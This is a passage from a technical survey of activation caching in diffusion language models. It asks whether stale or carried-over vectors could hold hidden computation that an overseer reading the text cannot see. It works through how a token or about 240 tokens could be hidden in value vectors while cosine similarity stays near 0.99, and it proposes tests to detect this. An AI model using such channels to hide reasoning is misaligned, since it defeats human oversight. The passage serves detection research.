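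In each layer, drift was smallest for the token that received the most attention, so Elastic-Cache tests that token for drift. The paper proves only that this token's drift is at most slightly above the average. Other tokens may have drifted much further, so Elastic-Cache can miss considerable drift in the entries it keeps.

Drift also depends on how many tokens the program commits at once. On GSM8K with LLaDA-1.5, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues report that drift grew as the program committed more tokens per step, up to an average of about five. Elastic-Cache's update frequency rose from 5.6% to 17.2% in response. Measurements taken at one token per step may therefore understate drift at the faster settings people use in practice.

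### Drift after surprising tokens

EntropyCache refreshes its stored activations when a newly committed token had high entropy, meaning that the network's prediction was uncertain. To justify this, Cheong and colleagues compared the highest entropy among the newly committed tokens with the average change in value vectors at the next step. Over the 256 steps of one GSM8K answer, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.64, where 1 would mean that both rank the steps in the same order.

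They then repeated the comparison on the 64 problems from each test, with at least 12,000 steps per test. The correlation was 0.62 on GSM8K, 0.61 on MBPP, 0.56 on MATH500 and 0.38 on HumanEval. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, is 38% on GSM8K and 14% on HumanEval, so entropy leaves most of the variation in drift unexplained.

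These figures leave out the steps in which the program fills the space after a complete answer with end-of-text markers. The network predicts these markers with near certainty, yet the value vectors change noticeably when they are committed. Cheong and colleagues consider this change harmless for their cache, which is reasonable because the answer is already complete. Still, it shows that substantial drift can follow confident predictions.

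They suggest the correlation arises because, when the network gives a token a very high probability, its vectors already reflect that token before the program writes it into the text, so writing it changes them little. If this is right, a cache can hold the content of tokens that are not yet in the text.

A simpler explanation is that easily predicted tokens, such as a comma or the second half of a word, often add little meaning and might change the other vectors very little even if the network had not predicted them. A correlation cannot separate the two explanations. To test between them, an experimenter could replace the predicted token with an equally ordinary but unexpected one. If the vectors then changed much more, that would suggest they had already reflected the predicted token.

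### What a similarity near 1 can hide

A cosine similarity of 0.99 sounds like near identity, but the part of the stored vector at right angles to the fresh one is larger than the number suggests. For a similarity of $s$, its share of the vector's length is

$$\sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

This comes to 14% for a similarity of 0.99, 31% for 0.95 and 54% for 0.84.

Even a much smaller difference could carry a whole token. In LLaDA 8B, the value at one position and layer consists of 4,096 numbers. Suppose that 17 of these are zero in the fresh vector and that all the others are either 1 or −1. The stored vector is the same, except that the 17 zeros have been replaced by a pattern of 1 and −1 that encodes one token from the vocabulary. The similarity between the two vectors is

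$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}096 - 17}{4{,}096}} \approx 0.998$$

A later part of the network could read this token with fixed weights, because those 17 places would otherwise be zero. Changing each of the 4,096 numbers by 0.1, up or down, could encode 4,096 bits, or about 240 tokens, while keeping the similarity at about 0.995. The measurements provide no evidence that LLaDA uses such a code, but they could not rule one out.

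The limits derived from a text's possible histories are therefore more useful here than similarity. On GSM8K, with one token per step, dKV-Cache-Decode can add at most about 34 bits of information to the current text. In the example above, similarity would still be 0.996 with 34 bits added, so a similarity close to 1 does not lower the limit.

Stored activations can drift far from fresh ones without carrying much extra information. Fast-dLLM's stored activations add no information to the current text, however far they have drifted, because running the model on that text with the current block masked would reproduce them.

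Cosine similarity also ignores length. If a stored key points in the same direction as the fresh one but is twice as long, the similarity is 1, yet every match score with that key doubles. Suppose a query attends to two positions with scores of 2 and 0, which gives them 88% and 12% of the attention. Doubling the first key's length raises its share to 98%. Ma et al. and Nguyen-Tri et al. used Euclidean distance, which includes changes in length but depends on the scale of the vectors, so it is hard to compare across layers.

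How much drift matters depends on how the network uses the vector. Even a large error in a key or value has almost no effect if no position attends to it, while a small error can change which of two masked positions is filled first when their confidences are 0.91 and 0.90. Jin and colleagues found that cached runs filled positions in a different order from uncached runs even when the predicted tokens agreed.

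### What the vectors at masked positions encode

Drift measures how far a vector has moved but not what information it contains. To study that information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. If the probe works on examples outside its training data, the activations contain information about that property.

The final vector at each masked position must contain a tentative prediction, because the network computes its token probabilities from that vector. But the cache holds keys and values from within the layers, where the prediction is still unfinished. A probe could show at which layer the future token can first be decoded and how well the keys and values preserve it.

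Stored vectors need a stricter test, because a probe might succeed on one using only information that the fresh vector also contains. In the problem about Lily, for example, reading "72" from a stored vector would not show that the cache had preserved anything if a fresh pass also predicted 72.

A useful test would use cases where the prediction has changed since the program stored the vector, for example from "68" to "72". The researcher would train one probe on stored vectors and another on fresh ones to identify the earlier prediction. If only the probe on stored vectors could recover "68", the drift would contain a result that the network no longer produces from the current text. A comparison with the full trajectory of saved texts would show whether an overseer could have worked out the earlier prediction from those texts.

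None of the measurements described here tests cached vectors in this way. Cheong and colleagues traced paths for two positions using principal component analysis, which reduces each vector to its components along the few directions with the most variation. The paths show that the vectors move, but they do not identify a token or an intermediate result.

The closest evidence concerns the network's output confidence, not its stored keys and values. Jin and colleagues tried confidence as an extra signal for the router in TraceQuery, although the final version doesn't use it. On 17,670 positions held out from training, they tested how many of the next five positions the router could identify from different signals. With attention and the layout of the masks, it identified 61%. Adding fresh confidence values raised this to 78%, while adding old values instead gave about 65%, 13 percentage points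 lower. The old values therefore retained some information about the order in which the model would fill the text, but lost most of their benefit.

A successful probe on stored vectors would show only that they contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes.

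## Experiments that alter the cache and score the answers

Turning on a cache is itself an experiment of this kind, because the network then uses old vectors instead of computing fresh ones. The groups that designed the caches ran this experiment on standard tests, mainly to check that their methods did no harm. Their scores are also relevant to hidden computation, because if a cache leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, whatever the old vectors contain has had little net effect on accuracy.

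### Scores with and without a cache

The table lists typical results and some of the largest changes from comparisons in which only the cache differed. The last column gives each change as a number of questions, because the tests differ greatly in size. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, IFEval 541, MBPP 500, GPQA 448 and HumanEval 164. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions such as a minimum length.

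| Cache | Model | Test | Score without cache (%) | Score with cache (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixCache | LLaDA | GSM8K, 256 positions | 79.3 | 79.5 | about +3 |
| PrefixCache | LLaDA | IFEval, 256 positions | 57.1 | 53.6 | −19 |
| PrefixCache | Dream | MBPP, 256 positions | 56.6 | 53.2 | −17 |
| PrefixCache | Dream | HumanEval, 256 positions | 49.4 | 53.7 | +7 |
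| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | GSM8K | 77.56 | 78.85 | +17 |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | GPQA | 30.80 | 28.13 | −12 |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | HumanEval | 39.63 | 46.34 | +11 |
| dLLM-Cache | LLaDA Instruct | GSM8K | 77.48 | 78.54 | +14 |
| dLLM-Cache | Dream Instruct | HumanEval | 57.92 | 56.09 | −3 |

Wu and colleagues write that accuracy stays within one or two points of the original model on all tests, but they report losses of 3.5 points on IFEval and 3.4 on MBPP. PrefixCache lowered the score in 12 of their 18 combinations of model, test and answer length, and raised it in the other 6. The loss on IFEval shrank to 0.5 points when the answers had 512 positions, so the cache does not seem to make LLaDA consistently worse at following instructions.

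dLLM-Cache had smaller effects. Across the 32 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, 14 scores rose, 14 fell and 4 stayed the same, and none moved by more than 1.83 points. The two models differed, however. LLaDA's score rose in 11 of 16 cases, while Dream's fell in 10 of 16. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, the average fell from 39.14 to 38.61 for LLaDA and from 33.04 to 32.70 for Dream.

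Jiang and colleagues compared three caches on six tests. LLaDA averaged 43.6% without a cache, 43.8% with dLLM-Cache, 43.4% with Fast-dLLM and 44.4% with d²Cache. Dream's averages, in the same order, were 51.4%, 50.9%, 51.7% and 53.4%. Scores on single tests can change more than these averages. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, d²Cache lowered LLaDA's score from 37.5% to 33.1%.

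### Comparison with fewer steps

A steady score is informative only if the test can detect damage. Ma and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they also ran both models without a cache but with half as many steps. With half the steps, the program commits two tokens per pass and chooses each before the other is in the text.

| Model and test | All steps (%) | Half the steps (%) | All steps with dKV-Cache-Decode (%) |
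|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 77.56 | 77.91 | 78.85 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 40.4 | 33.8 | 40.4 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 39.63 | 33.54 | 46.34 |
| Dream, GPQA | 36.83 | 35.49 | 35.71 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 76.88 | 68.08 | 76.57 |
| Dream, MBPP | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.4 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 57.93 | 37.20 | 57.32 |

LLaDA's GSM8K score did not fall when the number of steps was halved, so that test may not detect a moderate disturbance. Dream's scores on GSM8K, MBPP and HumanEval are more informative, since halving the steps lowered them by between 9 and 21 points. The cache lowered them by between 0.3 and 2.4 points. Dream's answers evidently depend far more on having the newest token in the text than on having up-to-date vectors for the older tokens.

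The cache lowered Dream's scores on GSM8K and HumanEval more when the program committed two tokens per step instead of one. At two tokens per step, it lowered the score from 68.81% to 65.35% on GSM8K and from 37.20% to 31.70% on HumanEval. At one token per step, both losses were below one point. On MBPP, the loss was slightly smaller at two tokens per step, at 1.8 points instead of 2.4. The larger losses probably occur because twice as many new tokens appear between refreshes, so the stored vectors become more out of date.

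### Caches without their safeguards

The designers also weakened their caches to find out which parts of each method mattered. Removing the one-step delay from dKV-Cache had the most dramatic effect. Ma and colleagues plotted accuracy against the cache ratio, the average share of positions whose keys and values come from the cache. Without the delay, accuracy was acceptable at low ratios but fell almost to zero at high ones. With the delay, it stayed close to the uncached level.

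Without the delay, the program stores a mask's vectors from a pass in which the network was already confident enough to commit the token, so the upper-layer vectors probably contained much of the prediction. If other positions could read a tentative prediction from a mask's keys and values as easily as they read a token, leaving out the delay would do little harm. The collapse suggests that they can't, at least not well enough to produce a correct answer. It doesn't prove that they read nothing, because the stored lower-layer vectors describe only a mask, which alone may ruin the answer.

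A similar drop on Dream probably has a different cause. Storing the position that holds the new token, instead of the one that predicted it, cut the GSM8K score from 76.34% to 32.68%. A stored position makes no new predictions, and Dream uses the new token's position to predict the next token, so the program may have lost predictions that were still needed.

Lengthening the refresh interval lowered scores much less. Ma and colleagues found only a small loss on GSM8K when they refreshed dKV-Cache-Decode every 16 steps. Liu and colleagues varied the intervals of dLLM-Cache for Dream on GPQA. Refreshing the answer's vectors every 2, 4 or 6 steps gave 36.16%, 35.04% and 33.92%, so each longer interval lost five more questions. Refreshing the prompt's vectors every 10, 25, 50 or 100 steps gave 35.04% each time. Four runs with very different answers would be unlikely to get the same score, so the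 age of the prompt's vectors probably had little effect on the answers themselves.

Reusing the vectors of nearby masks seems riskier. dKV-Cache-Greedy reuses the entries of most masked positions, though never one more than a step old. LLaDA scored 67.93% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 72.25% in an uncached run that also filled positions in random order. Recomputing a small window of neighbours raised the GSM8K score only to 68.23%, but it recovered about a third of the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

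Fast-dLLM reuses cached entries for longer when its blocks are larger. Wu and colleagues tested block sizes from 4 to 256 positions and found that small blocks gave the best accuracy, while large ones risked a mismatch between the cache and the current text. They chose 32 to balance accuracy and speed. They also compared PrefixCache with DualCache, and the table gives LLaDA's scores on GSM8K. All the runs, including those without a cache, used the threshold rule.

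| Worked examples | Answer positions | No cache (%) | PrefixCache (%) | DualCache (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 76.9 |
| 8 | 512 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 74.7 |

DualCache scored higher than PrefixCache in two comparisons and lower in two, never by more than 0.6 points. The activations it stores for masked positions may contain tentative predictions, but these neither helped nor hurt the score consistently. Both caches lowered the score by 2 to 4 points on the longer answers. With PrefixCache, the model answered about 54 fewer questions correctly at 512 positions, a drop that chance would not easily explain.

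Liu and colleagues ran dLLM-Cache without partial updates, so the program recomputed nothing in the answer between refreshes. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped sharply as the refresh interval grew, even though the program recomputed the prompt at every step. The drop may come from committing several tokens from one set of predictions, which is a simpler explanation than harm from old vectors. Because the program reuses all the attention and feed-forward outputs, its predictions at masked positions don't change until the next refresh. At an interval of 7, it therefore commits seven tokens from each set of predictions, which amounts to about 37 passes for 256 tokens. Without any cache, cutting the number of steps from 256 to 32 lowered the score of the base version of LLaDA from 69.06% to 22.25%.

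The score also depends on which positions a partial update recomputes. With a quarter of the answer recomputed in each partial update, LLaDA scored 78.54% on GSM8K when the program chose positions by the cosine similarity of their value vectors and 55.95% when it used Euclidean distance. In principle, both measures should pick out the positions whose vectors have changed, but they may break ties among unchanged positions differently, so that different masks get new predictions. If that explains the gap, this loss too comes more from old predictions than from old keys and values.

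### Deleting entries and storing them less precisely

Researchers can also test how much the answers depend on the cache by deleting some of its entries, so that no position can attend to them. *Sparse-dLLM* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, called eviction, to speed up diffusion language models. Deletion is a stricter test for hidden computation than refreshing. If deleting an entry doesn't change the next prediction, that prediction did not depend on anything the entry alone contained. It may still depend on information that other entries also contain, so a researcher would have to delete groups of entries to rule this out.

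Attention weights give a rough idea of which cache entries would matter if deleted, but they cannot replace deleting the entries and scoring the answers. *Flash-dLLM* (Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen, 2026) reports that in the middle layers of LLaDA-1.5, the 32 committed tokens that received the most attention accounted for up to half of all attention. Its method recomputes the most-attended tokens at every step and keeps the stored entries for the rest. However, at least half of the attention in those layers goes to other tokens, and a position with a small weight can contain the one number that a problem needs.

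Quantization keeps every entry but stores each number with fewer bits. Tai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Quantization for Diffusion Language Models*, point out that this adds a second error to the drift. If $f$ is the fresh vector, $c$ the stored one and $Q(c)$ its low-precision version, then

$$Q(c) - f = \underbrace{(c - f)}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{(Q(c) - c)}_{\text{rounding}}$$

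In a left-to-right model the drift is zero, so reducing the rounding error always brings the stored vectors closer to freshly computed ones. In a diffusion model, drift and rounding error can add up or partly cancel, so storing the vectors more precisely does not guarantee better answers.

Tai and colleagues tested PrefixCache and DualCache on LLaDA and Dream, storing each cached number in 4 or 2 bits instead of the usual 16. Their method, dLLM-KVQ, protects keys from rounding error more than values, because an error in a key can redirect attention to a different position, while an error in a value changes only the content taken from a position already chosen. In each group of tokens, it keeps up to four keys at high precision, selected by the attention they receive, their rounding error, or the product of the two.

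dLLM-KVQ had the highest average score of the quantized methods for both models, both caches and both precisions. The comparison included KIVI and KVQuant, two methods that the group adapted from left-to-right models. This suggests that a few keys matter more than the rest, but a ranking of quantized methods does not measure how far the answers depend on fine detail in the store. For that, the relevant comparison is between a quantized cache and the same cache at full precision.

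Such a comparison could rule out some hidden codes, such as the earlier example in which the network encodes a message by moving each 1 or −1 in a value vector up or down by 0.1. The numbers then range from −1.1 to 1.1. With 4 bits, the program can store 16 levels about 0.15 apart, so 0.9 and 1.1 stay distinct and the message survives. With 2 bits, it can store only four levels, about 0.73 apart, so 0.9 and 1.1 both round to 1.1 and the message is lost. If the answers stayed the same at 2 bits, they could not have depended on a message of this kind.

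Low precision still leaves room for hidden content. At 2 bits per number, the keys and values at one position in LLaDA 8B take up 524,288 bits, enough to encode about 30,000 tokens. A code that used coarse differences could fit in a small part of that.

### Why caching sometimes raises the score

In tests by Ma and colleagues, dKV-Cache-Decode improved LLaDA's scores on longer answers. With 512 positions, the score rose from 80.97% to 83.13% on GSM8K and from 39.63% to 46.34% on HumanEval. These gains are surprising because the cache only approximates the original computation. Ma and colleagues suggest that existing diffusion models use context poorly during generation, and they read the gains as a sign that bidirectional attention gathers information inefficiently over long texts.

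If that were the main reason, the gain should appear in other long answers too. On MBPP, also with 512 positions, LLaDA's score did not change. Dream's score fell slightly on both programming tests. PrefixCache and DualCache lowered LLaDA's GSM8K scores most clearly at 512 and 1,024 positions, although the program also committed several tokens at once in those runs.

The alternative is chance. The gain on HumanEval comes to 11 of 164 problems. LLaDA always picks the most likely token here, so running the same program again should give nearly the same result. But a small disturbance of any kind can tip some problems from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Let $b$ be the number of problems that the cache turned right and $c$ the number that it turned wrong, so that $b - c = 11$. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the difference $b - c$ has a standard deviation of

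$$\sqrt{b + c}$$

If the cache changed only 11 outcomes, all for the better, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about 1 in 1,000. If it changed 31, improving 21 and worsening 10, the probability rises to about 7%. Readers cannot tell from the two scores which of these happened. HumanEval also showed the largest change of six tests, and the largest of several results is more likely to be due to chance than the result of a test chosen in advance.

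Judging by other groups' results, chance is the better explanation for the HumanEval result. The table gives LLaDA Instruct's scores from four papers, all measured with 512 answer positions and no worked examples.

| Tested by | No cache (%) | dKV-Cache (%) | Fast-dLLM (%) | dLLM-Cache (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 39.63 | 46.34 | | |
| Wu and colleagues | 43.9 | | 45.7 | |
| Liu and colleagues | 38.71 | 37.20 | 36.59 | 39.02 |
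| Jiang and colleagues | 45.1 | | 43.9 | 44.5 |

dKV-Cache raised the score in its designers' test and lowered it in the test by Liu and colleagues. Fast-dLLM raised it once and lowered it twice. Even without a cache, the four groups' scores span 6.4 points, presumably because of differences in prompts and evaluation code. This is nearly as large as the gain that Ma and colleagues set out to explain.

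HumanEval also accounts for the apparent gain from d²Cache. Jiang and colleagues tested their new writing order with and without the cache on GSM8K, MBPP, HumanEval and MATH500. The cache raised the average score from 50.3% to 51.2% for LLaDA and from 58.8% to 60.6% for Dream. HumanEval scores rose by 3.7 and 7.3 points, while the gains and losses on the other three tests almost cancelled out for both models.

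The case for a real gain is stronger on GSM8K. dKV-Cache raised LLaDA's score there by 17 questions in the test by Ma and colleagues and by 24 in the one by Liu and colleagues. But small gains can easily appear on this test without a real improvement. Liu and colleagues report 78.54% for dLLM-Cache in their main results and 79.83% in a later comparison with apparently the same settings. That is a difference of 17 questions, larger than the 14-question difference between their cached and uncached runs. Dream's GSM8K score also did not improve with dKV-Cache in either group's tests.

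The HumanEval gain is probably due to chance, but a small effect on LLaDA's math performance may be real. Even if a gain is real, the scores don't show what caused it. The cache might preserve a useful intermediate result, or it might lead the model to fill the positions in a better order.

### What equal scores leave open

Two runs can get the same score while solving different problems. PrefixCache changed LLaDA's GSM8K score from 79.3% to 79.5%. If the cached and uncached runs had no wrong answers on the same problems, their outcomes would differ on about 41% of the problems, or more than 500. The real number is surely much lower, but a tighter upper bound cannot be derived from the scores alone.

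The score also depends only on the final answer. In mathematics, the grading program usually compares one number and does not check the working. In Ma and colleagues' example of Lily's run, the cached and uncached outputs set out the calculation differently, but all reached 72.

Their other example has no single right answer, and the outputs differ more. They asked Dream for a story that ends with Joey and Rachel getting married. Without a cache, Joey's parents oppose the match until Rachel wins them over. With dKV-Cache-Decode, the couple meet in a New York coffee shop and no parents object. With dKV-Cache-Prefill, the wedding comes halfway through, and the story ends with the couple retiring to a cottage instead of with the wedding, as the prompt asked. If the program drew some tokens at random, two uncached runs could also differ this much, so we can't tell from these stories how much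 of the difference the cache caused.

Even two identical texts would not prove that the network did the same computation. A token with a probability of 99% in the fresh pass might have 60% in the cached one and still win. Comparing probabilities would reveal this. At each step of a cached run, a researcher could run a second, fresh pass on the same partly masked text and measure, for every masked position $i$,

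$$D_i = \sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the fresh probability of token $j$ and $q_{ij}$ the cached one. $D_i$ is zero if the two predictions agree completely. Because both passes start from the same text, this measures the effect of the old vectors at that step, without the differences that build up once two runs have written different words.

Tai and colleagues similarly define the aim of quantization as keeping the model's behaviour close to that of a full recomputation. To choose which keys to protect, they measure changes in attention, including whether the most-attended position stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that the model committed fewer tokens per step with their cache, which is a cruder sign that predictions changed. Neither measurement shows whether a change is a harmful error or a useful memory. An overseer needs to know which it is, because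 an error makes the model less accurate, while a memory lets it use earlier results that are missing from the text.

### Swapping in another run's cache

A more direct test would keep the text fixed and change only its history. A researcher would have the model reach the same partly masked text by two different trajectories and save the cache from each. She would then run the next step from that text once with each cache and compare the predictions. A difference larger than rounding error would mean that the model had used information from the history that the current text does not contain.

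Suppose two trajectories both end in the text "48 + 24 = □ km" and use dKV-Cache-Decode, with no refresh after the first step. In one, the program writes "48" and "24" early and "km" last. In the other, it writes "km" first, so the stored vectors for "km" were computed when the text had no numbers. If the probability of "72" depends on which cache the network receives, the order has influenced the answer through the cache.

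Fast-dLLM with its usual refresh at block boundaries would serve as a control, because trajectories that reach the same text always produce the same stored activations. Any difference in the predictions would indicate an experimental mistake or rounding error.

Someone has to force the program to follow different orders, and an order that the model would never choose might produce unusual vectors. Tai and colleagues built a tool, TRACE, that could help. It takes a question and a finished answer and reconstructs a plausible order in which the model could have written it:

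1. It assigns each token of the answer to a step in its block, with a fixed number of tokens per step.
2. It rebuilds the partly masked text at every step and computes how likely the model finds each token there.
3. It reassigns the tokens to steps so that the sum of their log-probabilities is as high as possible.
4. It repeats this until the order stops changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

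Tai and colleagues use these orders to tune dLLM-KVQ because the same answer can arise in many orders. For a swap test, a researcher could start TRACE from several initial assignments and keep the assignments that lead to different but plausible orders.

The result can be given in bits. With $J$ equally likely trajectories to the same text, let $p_j$ be the prediction at one masked position with the store from trajectory $j$, and $\bar p$ the average of these predictions. Then

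$$I = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{w} p_j(w) \log_2 \frac{p_j(w)}{\bar p(w)}$$

is the information that a token drawn from the prediction would reveal about the trajectory, where $w$ runs over the vocabulary. If one store gives "72" a probability of 90% and "68" the remaining 10%, and another gives 70% and 30%, $I$ is about 0.05 bits. It can never exceed $\log_2 J$, which is one bit for two trajectories.

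If the result were nonzero, the researcher would still need to check for plain sensitivity, because any disturbance of the keys and values might shift the predictions. The researcher could add random noise to one store, as large as the difference between the two stores, and measure how much the predictions shift. If the other run's store changed the predictions no more than the noise did, there would be little reason to think the network was using its content.

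The most revealing version would use a program that erases tokens. One run would write the wrong total "68", keep it while the network computed some of its cached entries, and then erase it. The other run would reach the same text without writing "68". If the cache from the first run made "68" more likely at the empty position and random noise did not, the network would be using a result that no longer appears in the text.

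## Models trained to keep state between steps

LLaDA and Dream never received activations from earlier steps during training. dKV-Cache, Fast-dLLM and their successors add reuse to finished models, so any useful information those models get from a stale vector is accidental. Training can instead restrict attention so that stored vectors never become stale, or teach the network to pass results from one step to the next without writing them as tokens.

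### Storing finished blocks without drift

*Block Diffusion* (2025) presents a model that generates blocks of tokens from left to right and fills the masks within each block by diffusion. If $x^b$ is block $b$ and $x^{<b}$ stands for all the blocks before it, the model gives a text of $B$ blocks the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{b=1}^{B} p\left(x^b \mid x^{<b}\right)$$

The instruction-tuned LLaDA also fills its answers block by block, but its attention covers the whole text, including the masks in later blocks. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) points out that a model trained with full-text attention needs the same attention when it generates, so it needs an approximate cache. A block diffusion model is trained with what *BlockGen* (2026) calls block-causal attention, in which each position attends to every position in its own block and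 earlier blocks, but to none in later blocks.

With this rule, the argument for an exact cache works again, with blocks in place of tokens. At every layer, the keys and values of block 1 depend only on block 1, because no token attends to a later block. Those of block 2 depend only on blocks 1 and 2, so once block 2 is full, no later token can change them.

The program generates each block as follows:

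1. It runs the denoising steps on the current block, which attends to the stored keys and values of all earlier blocks.
2. When the block is full, it runs the network once more on the finished tokens.
3. It adds the keys and values from this extra pass to the store and starts the next block.

The extra pass serves the same purpose as the one-step delay in dKV-Cache. At least one position is still masked during the last denoising step, so keys and values from that step would be computed from an unfinished block.

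The earlier answer, "48 + 24 = 72 km", can be split into two blocks of three positions. A block diffusion model computes the stored vectors for "48 + 24" from only the question and those three tokens, so recomputing them later would give the same values. PrefixCache on LLaDA stores vectors for the same tokens from a pass that also includes the three masks to their right. Once one of those masks becomes "=", a fresh pass gives different values.

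FreeCache also keeps finished blocks permanently and manages its cache in almost the same way, but it runs on LLaDA and Dream. Its cache is only approximate because those models were trained to predict from vectors that depend on the whole text. A block diffusion model never computes such vectors, so its cache matches what it used in training. Its finished blocks can never take later text into account, but the model was trained to predict under this restriction.

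Training shapes what these models store. The published algorithm computes the keys and values of the whole clean text in one pass, then predicts the masked tokens of each block from that block and the clean blocks before it. It lets prediction errors in later blocks adjust how the network computes the keys and values of earlier ones, so the network learns to store what will be useful later, as left-to-right models do. This hides nothing from an overseer, because anyone with the model can recompute the stored keys and values from the finished text. Training pressure can create a hidden memory only if what is stored can include information that the text doesn't determine.

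### The approximate part of Fast-dLLM v2

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast-dLLM v2*, 2025) turned two left-to-right Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, into block diffusion models. This took about 1 billion tokens of further training, compared with 580 billion for Dream. They attribute the difference to an attention rule similar to the one in the original models.

Each training text appears in two versions, with every token masked in one and visible in the other, so the network learns to predict all the tokens. The network also processes a clean copy next to each masked version, to supply the finished blocks that the masked blocks attend to. This makes the input twice as long, which *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* criticises for doubling the computation needed for training.

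The program generates text in blocks of 32 positions, divided into sub-blocks of 8. Its cache of finished blocks is exact. Within the current block, however, it uses DualCache from the original Fast-dLLM, which reuses keys and values on both sides of the sub-block being filled. Attention inside a block runs in both directions, so the stored entries for the other 24 positions become outdated as new tokens appear. Wu and colleagues write that such caches "are not equivalent to the original computation".

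*MAGE* (2026) lists Fast-dLLM v2 and LLaDA2.0 among the models that allow exact block-level caching. This is correct for Fast-dLLM v2 but leaves out the cache inside the block. *MAGE* also argues that errors in approximate caches accumulate over the denoising steps. Errors in the stored vectors can accumulate only until the next full refresh, so the objection applies more to methods such as d²Cache than to the original Fast-dLLM.

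Fast-dLLM v2 computes a block's keys and values again once the block is full, which replaces any approximate entries. At one token per step, an entry can be at most 31 steps old, or 7 if the program refreshes the inner cache at each sub-block boundary, as the original Fast-dLLM does at block boundaries. With that refresh, the inner cache could be rebuilt from the current text by masking the current sub-block, so it would add no information beyond what is in the text.

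Training includes nothing like this inner cache. It computes all the vectors of a block in the same pass, so even Fast-dLLM v2 has not been trained to use vectors stored from earlier steps.

Exact storage seems to reduce accuracy only a little overall. When it committed one token at a time, the smaller model averaged 45.0% over a range of tests. The original Qwen model averaged 44.3%, as did a version that Wu and colleagues trained further on the same data from left to right. Results on individual tests varied more. Compared with the original, the smaller model scored higher on GSM8K (62.0% against 57.0%) but lower on harder mathematics (38.1% against 46.8%). The larger model generated text up to 2.5 times as fast as its left-to-right counterpart and scored 5.2 points higher on GSM8K than LLaDA with the original Fast-dLLM. Developers who can afford some training therefore have a good reason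 to choose exact storage, whether or not they care about oversight. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing caches added after training as approximations and training with block-causal attention as the exception.

### Loopholing: from the last layer back to the first

Other groups train a model to pass extra vectors between steps because they consider it wasteful to keep only the tokens. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the waste with a vocabulary of two tokens. The network gives them probabilities of 49% and 51% in one case, and 20% and 80% in another. If the program draws the second token in both cases, the next step receives the same input, and the difference in probabilities is lost.

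Their method, Loopholing, keeps the vector from which the network made its prediction and adds it to the input of the next step:

$$e_t = E(z_t) + \operatorname{LN}(h_t), \qquad h_s = f(e_t, t), \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}\left(g(h_s)\right)$$

Here $z_t$ is the token or mask at a position, $E(z_t)$ is its embedding, and $h_t$ is the vector carried over from the previous step, which is zero at the start. $\operatorname{LN}$ rescales the carried vector, $f$ is the stack of layers, and $g$ converts the result into a score for every token. The new vector $h_s$ produces the prediction $p$ and is carried to the next step. Jo and colleagues could have passed on the probabilities instead, but that vector would be much longer because it needs an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

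Training on complete runs would take a lot of computation, since each step needs the vector from the step before. Jo and colleagues instead run the network twice on the same partly masked text. The first pass starts from a carried vector of zero and produces a new one, which the second pass receives as if it came from an earlier step. Only the second pass counts towards the training error, and a stop-gradient prevents the error from propagating back through the first. The network learns to use a carried vector but gets no direct training signal about what to put into one.

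Perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web texts, fell from 23.05 to 21.90. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts real text better. The improvement was larger for generated text, whose perplexity fell by 55% when Jo and colleagues scored it with GPT-2 Large, a left-to-right model. Dull or repetitive text can also score well on this measure, so a result on the puzzle Countdown is better evidence that the carried vector helps with calculation. Players of Countdown combine given numbers to reach a target, and accuracy on the four-number version rose from 45% to 56.3%.

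Loopholing breaks the proof that reuse at the same layer adds no depth. That proof starts from the fact that the vector entering the first layer comes directly from the text. Here it also contains the last layer's result from the previous step. In a network with $L$ layers, a path to layer $l$ in step $t$ can therefore pass through

$$(t-1)L + l$$

layers, whereas with an ordinary cache it passes through at most $l$. If working out the total of 72 takes 40 layers and the network has 32, the first step can do 32 layers of the work and the second step the other 8, without writing an intermediate number. Over 256 steps, a model the size of LLaDA 8B would reach a depth of about 606,000.

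In such a model, the carried vector would have 4,096 numbers per position, one sixty-fourth as many as the keys and values. Despite being smaller, it allows a far longer calculation because of where its content re-enters the network.

The carried vector adds about as much information as a cache does. Both are determined by the full trajectory, and in the masked version of Loopholing, committed tokens stay fixed. If an answer has 256 tokens and takes 256 steps, the history is the step at which each token was committed, which adds at most 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits to the final text. A cache that is never fully refreshed has a limit of the same order.

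A model that carries a vector between steps can also advance a calculation without changing the text. In many samplers, some steps commit no token, and without a carried vector, the next step mostly repeats the same work. Jo and colleagues designed Loopholing partly to make such steps useful. An overseer reading the log would then see two identical texts, although the network had run another full pass between them.

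### Learning to read a vector and learning to write one

Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, remove the stop-gradient. Their method, Relay, also adds the last layer's vector to the next step's input, but trains the network on two consecutive steps together:

1. The network processes the text, which starts as all masks, and the program uses the network's confidence to choose which positions to fill.
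2. The program puts the correct tokens from the training text into those positions.
3. The network processes the new text together with the carried vector.
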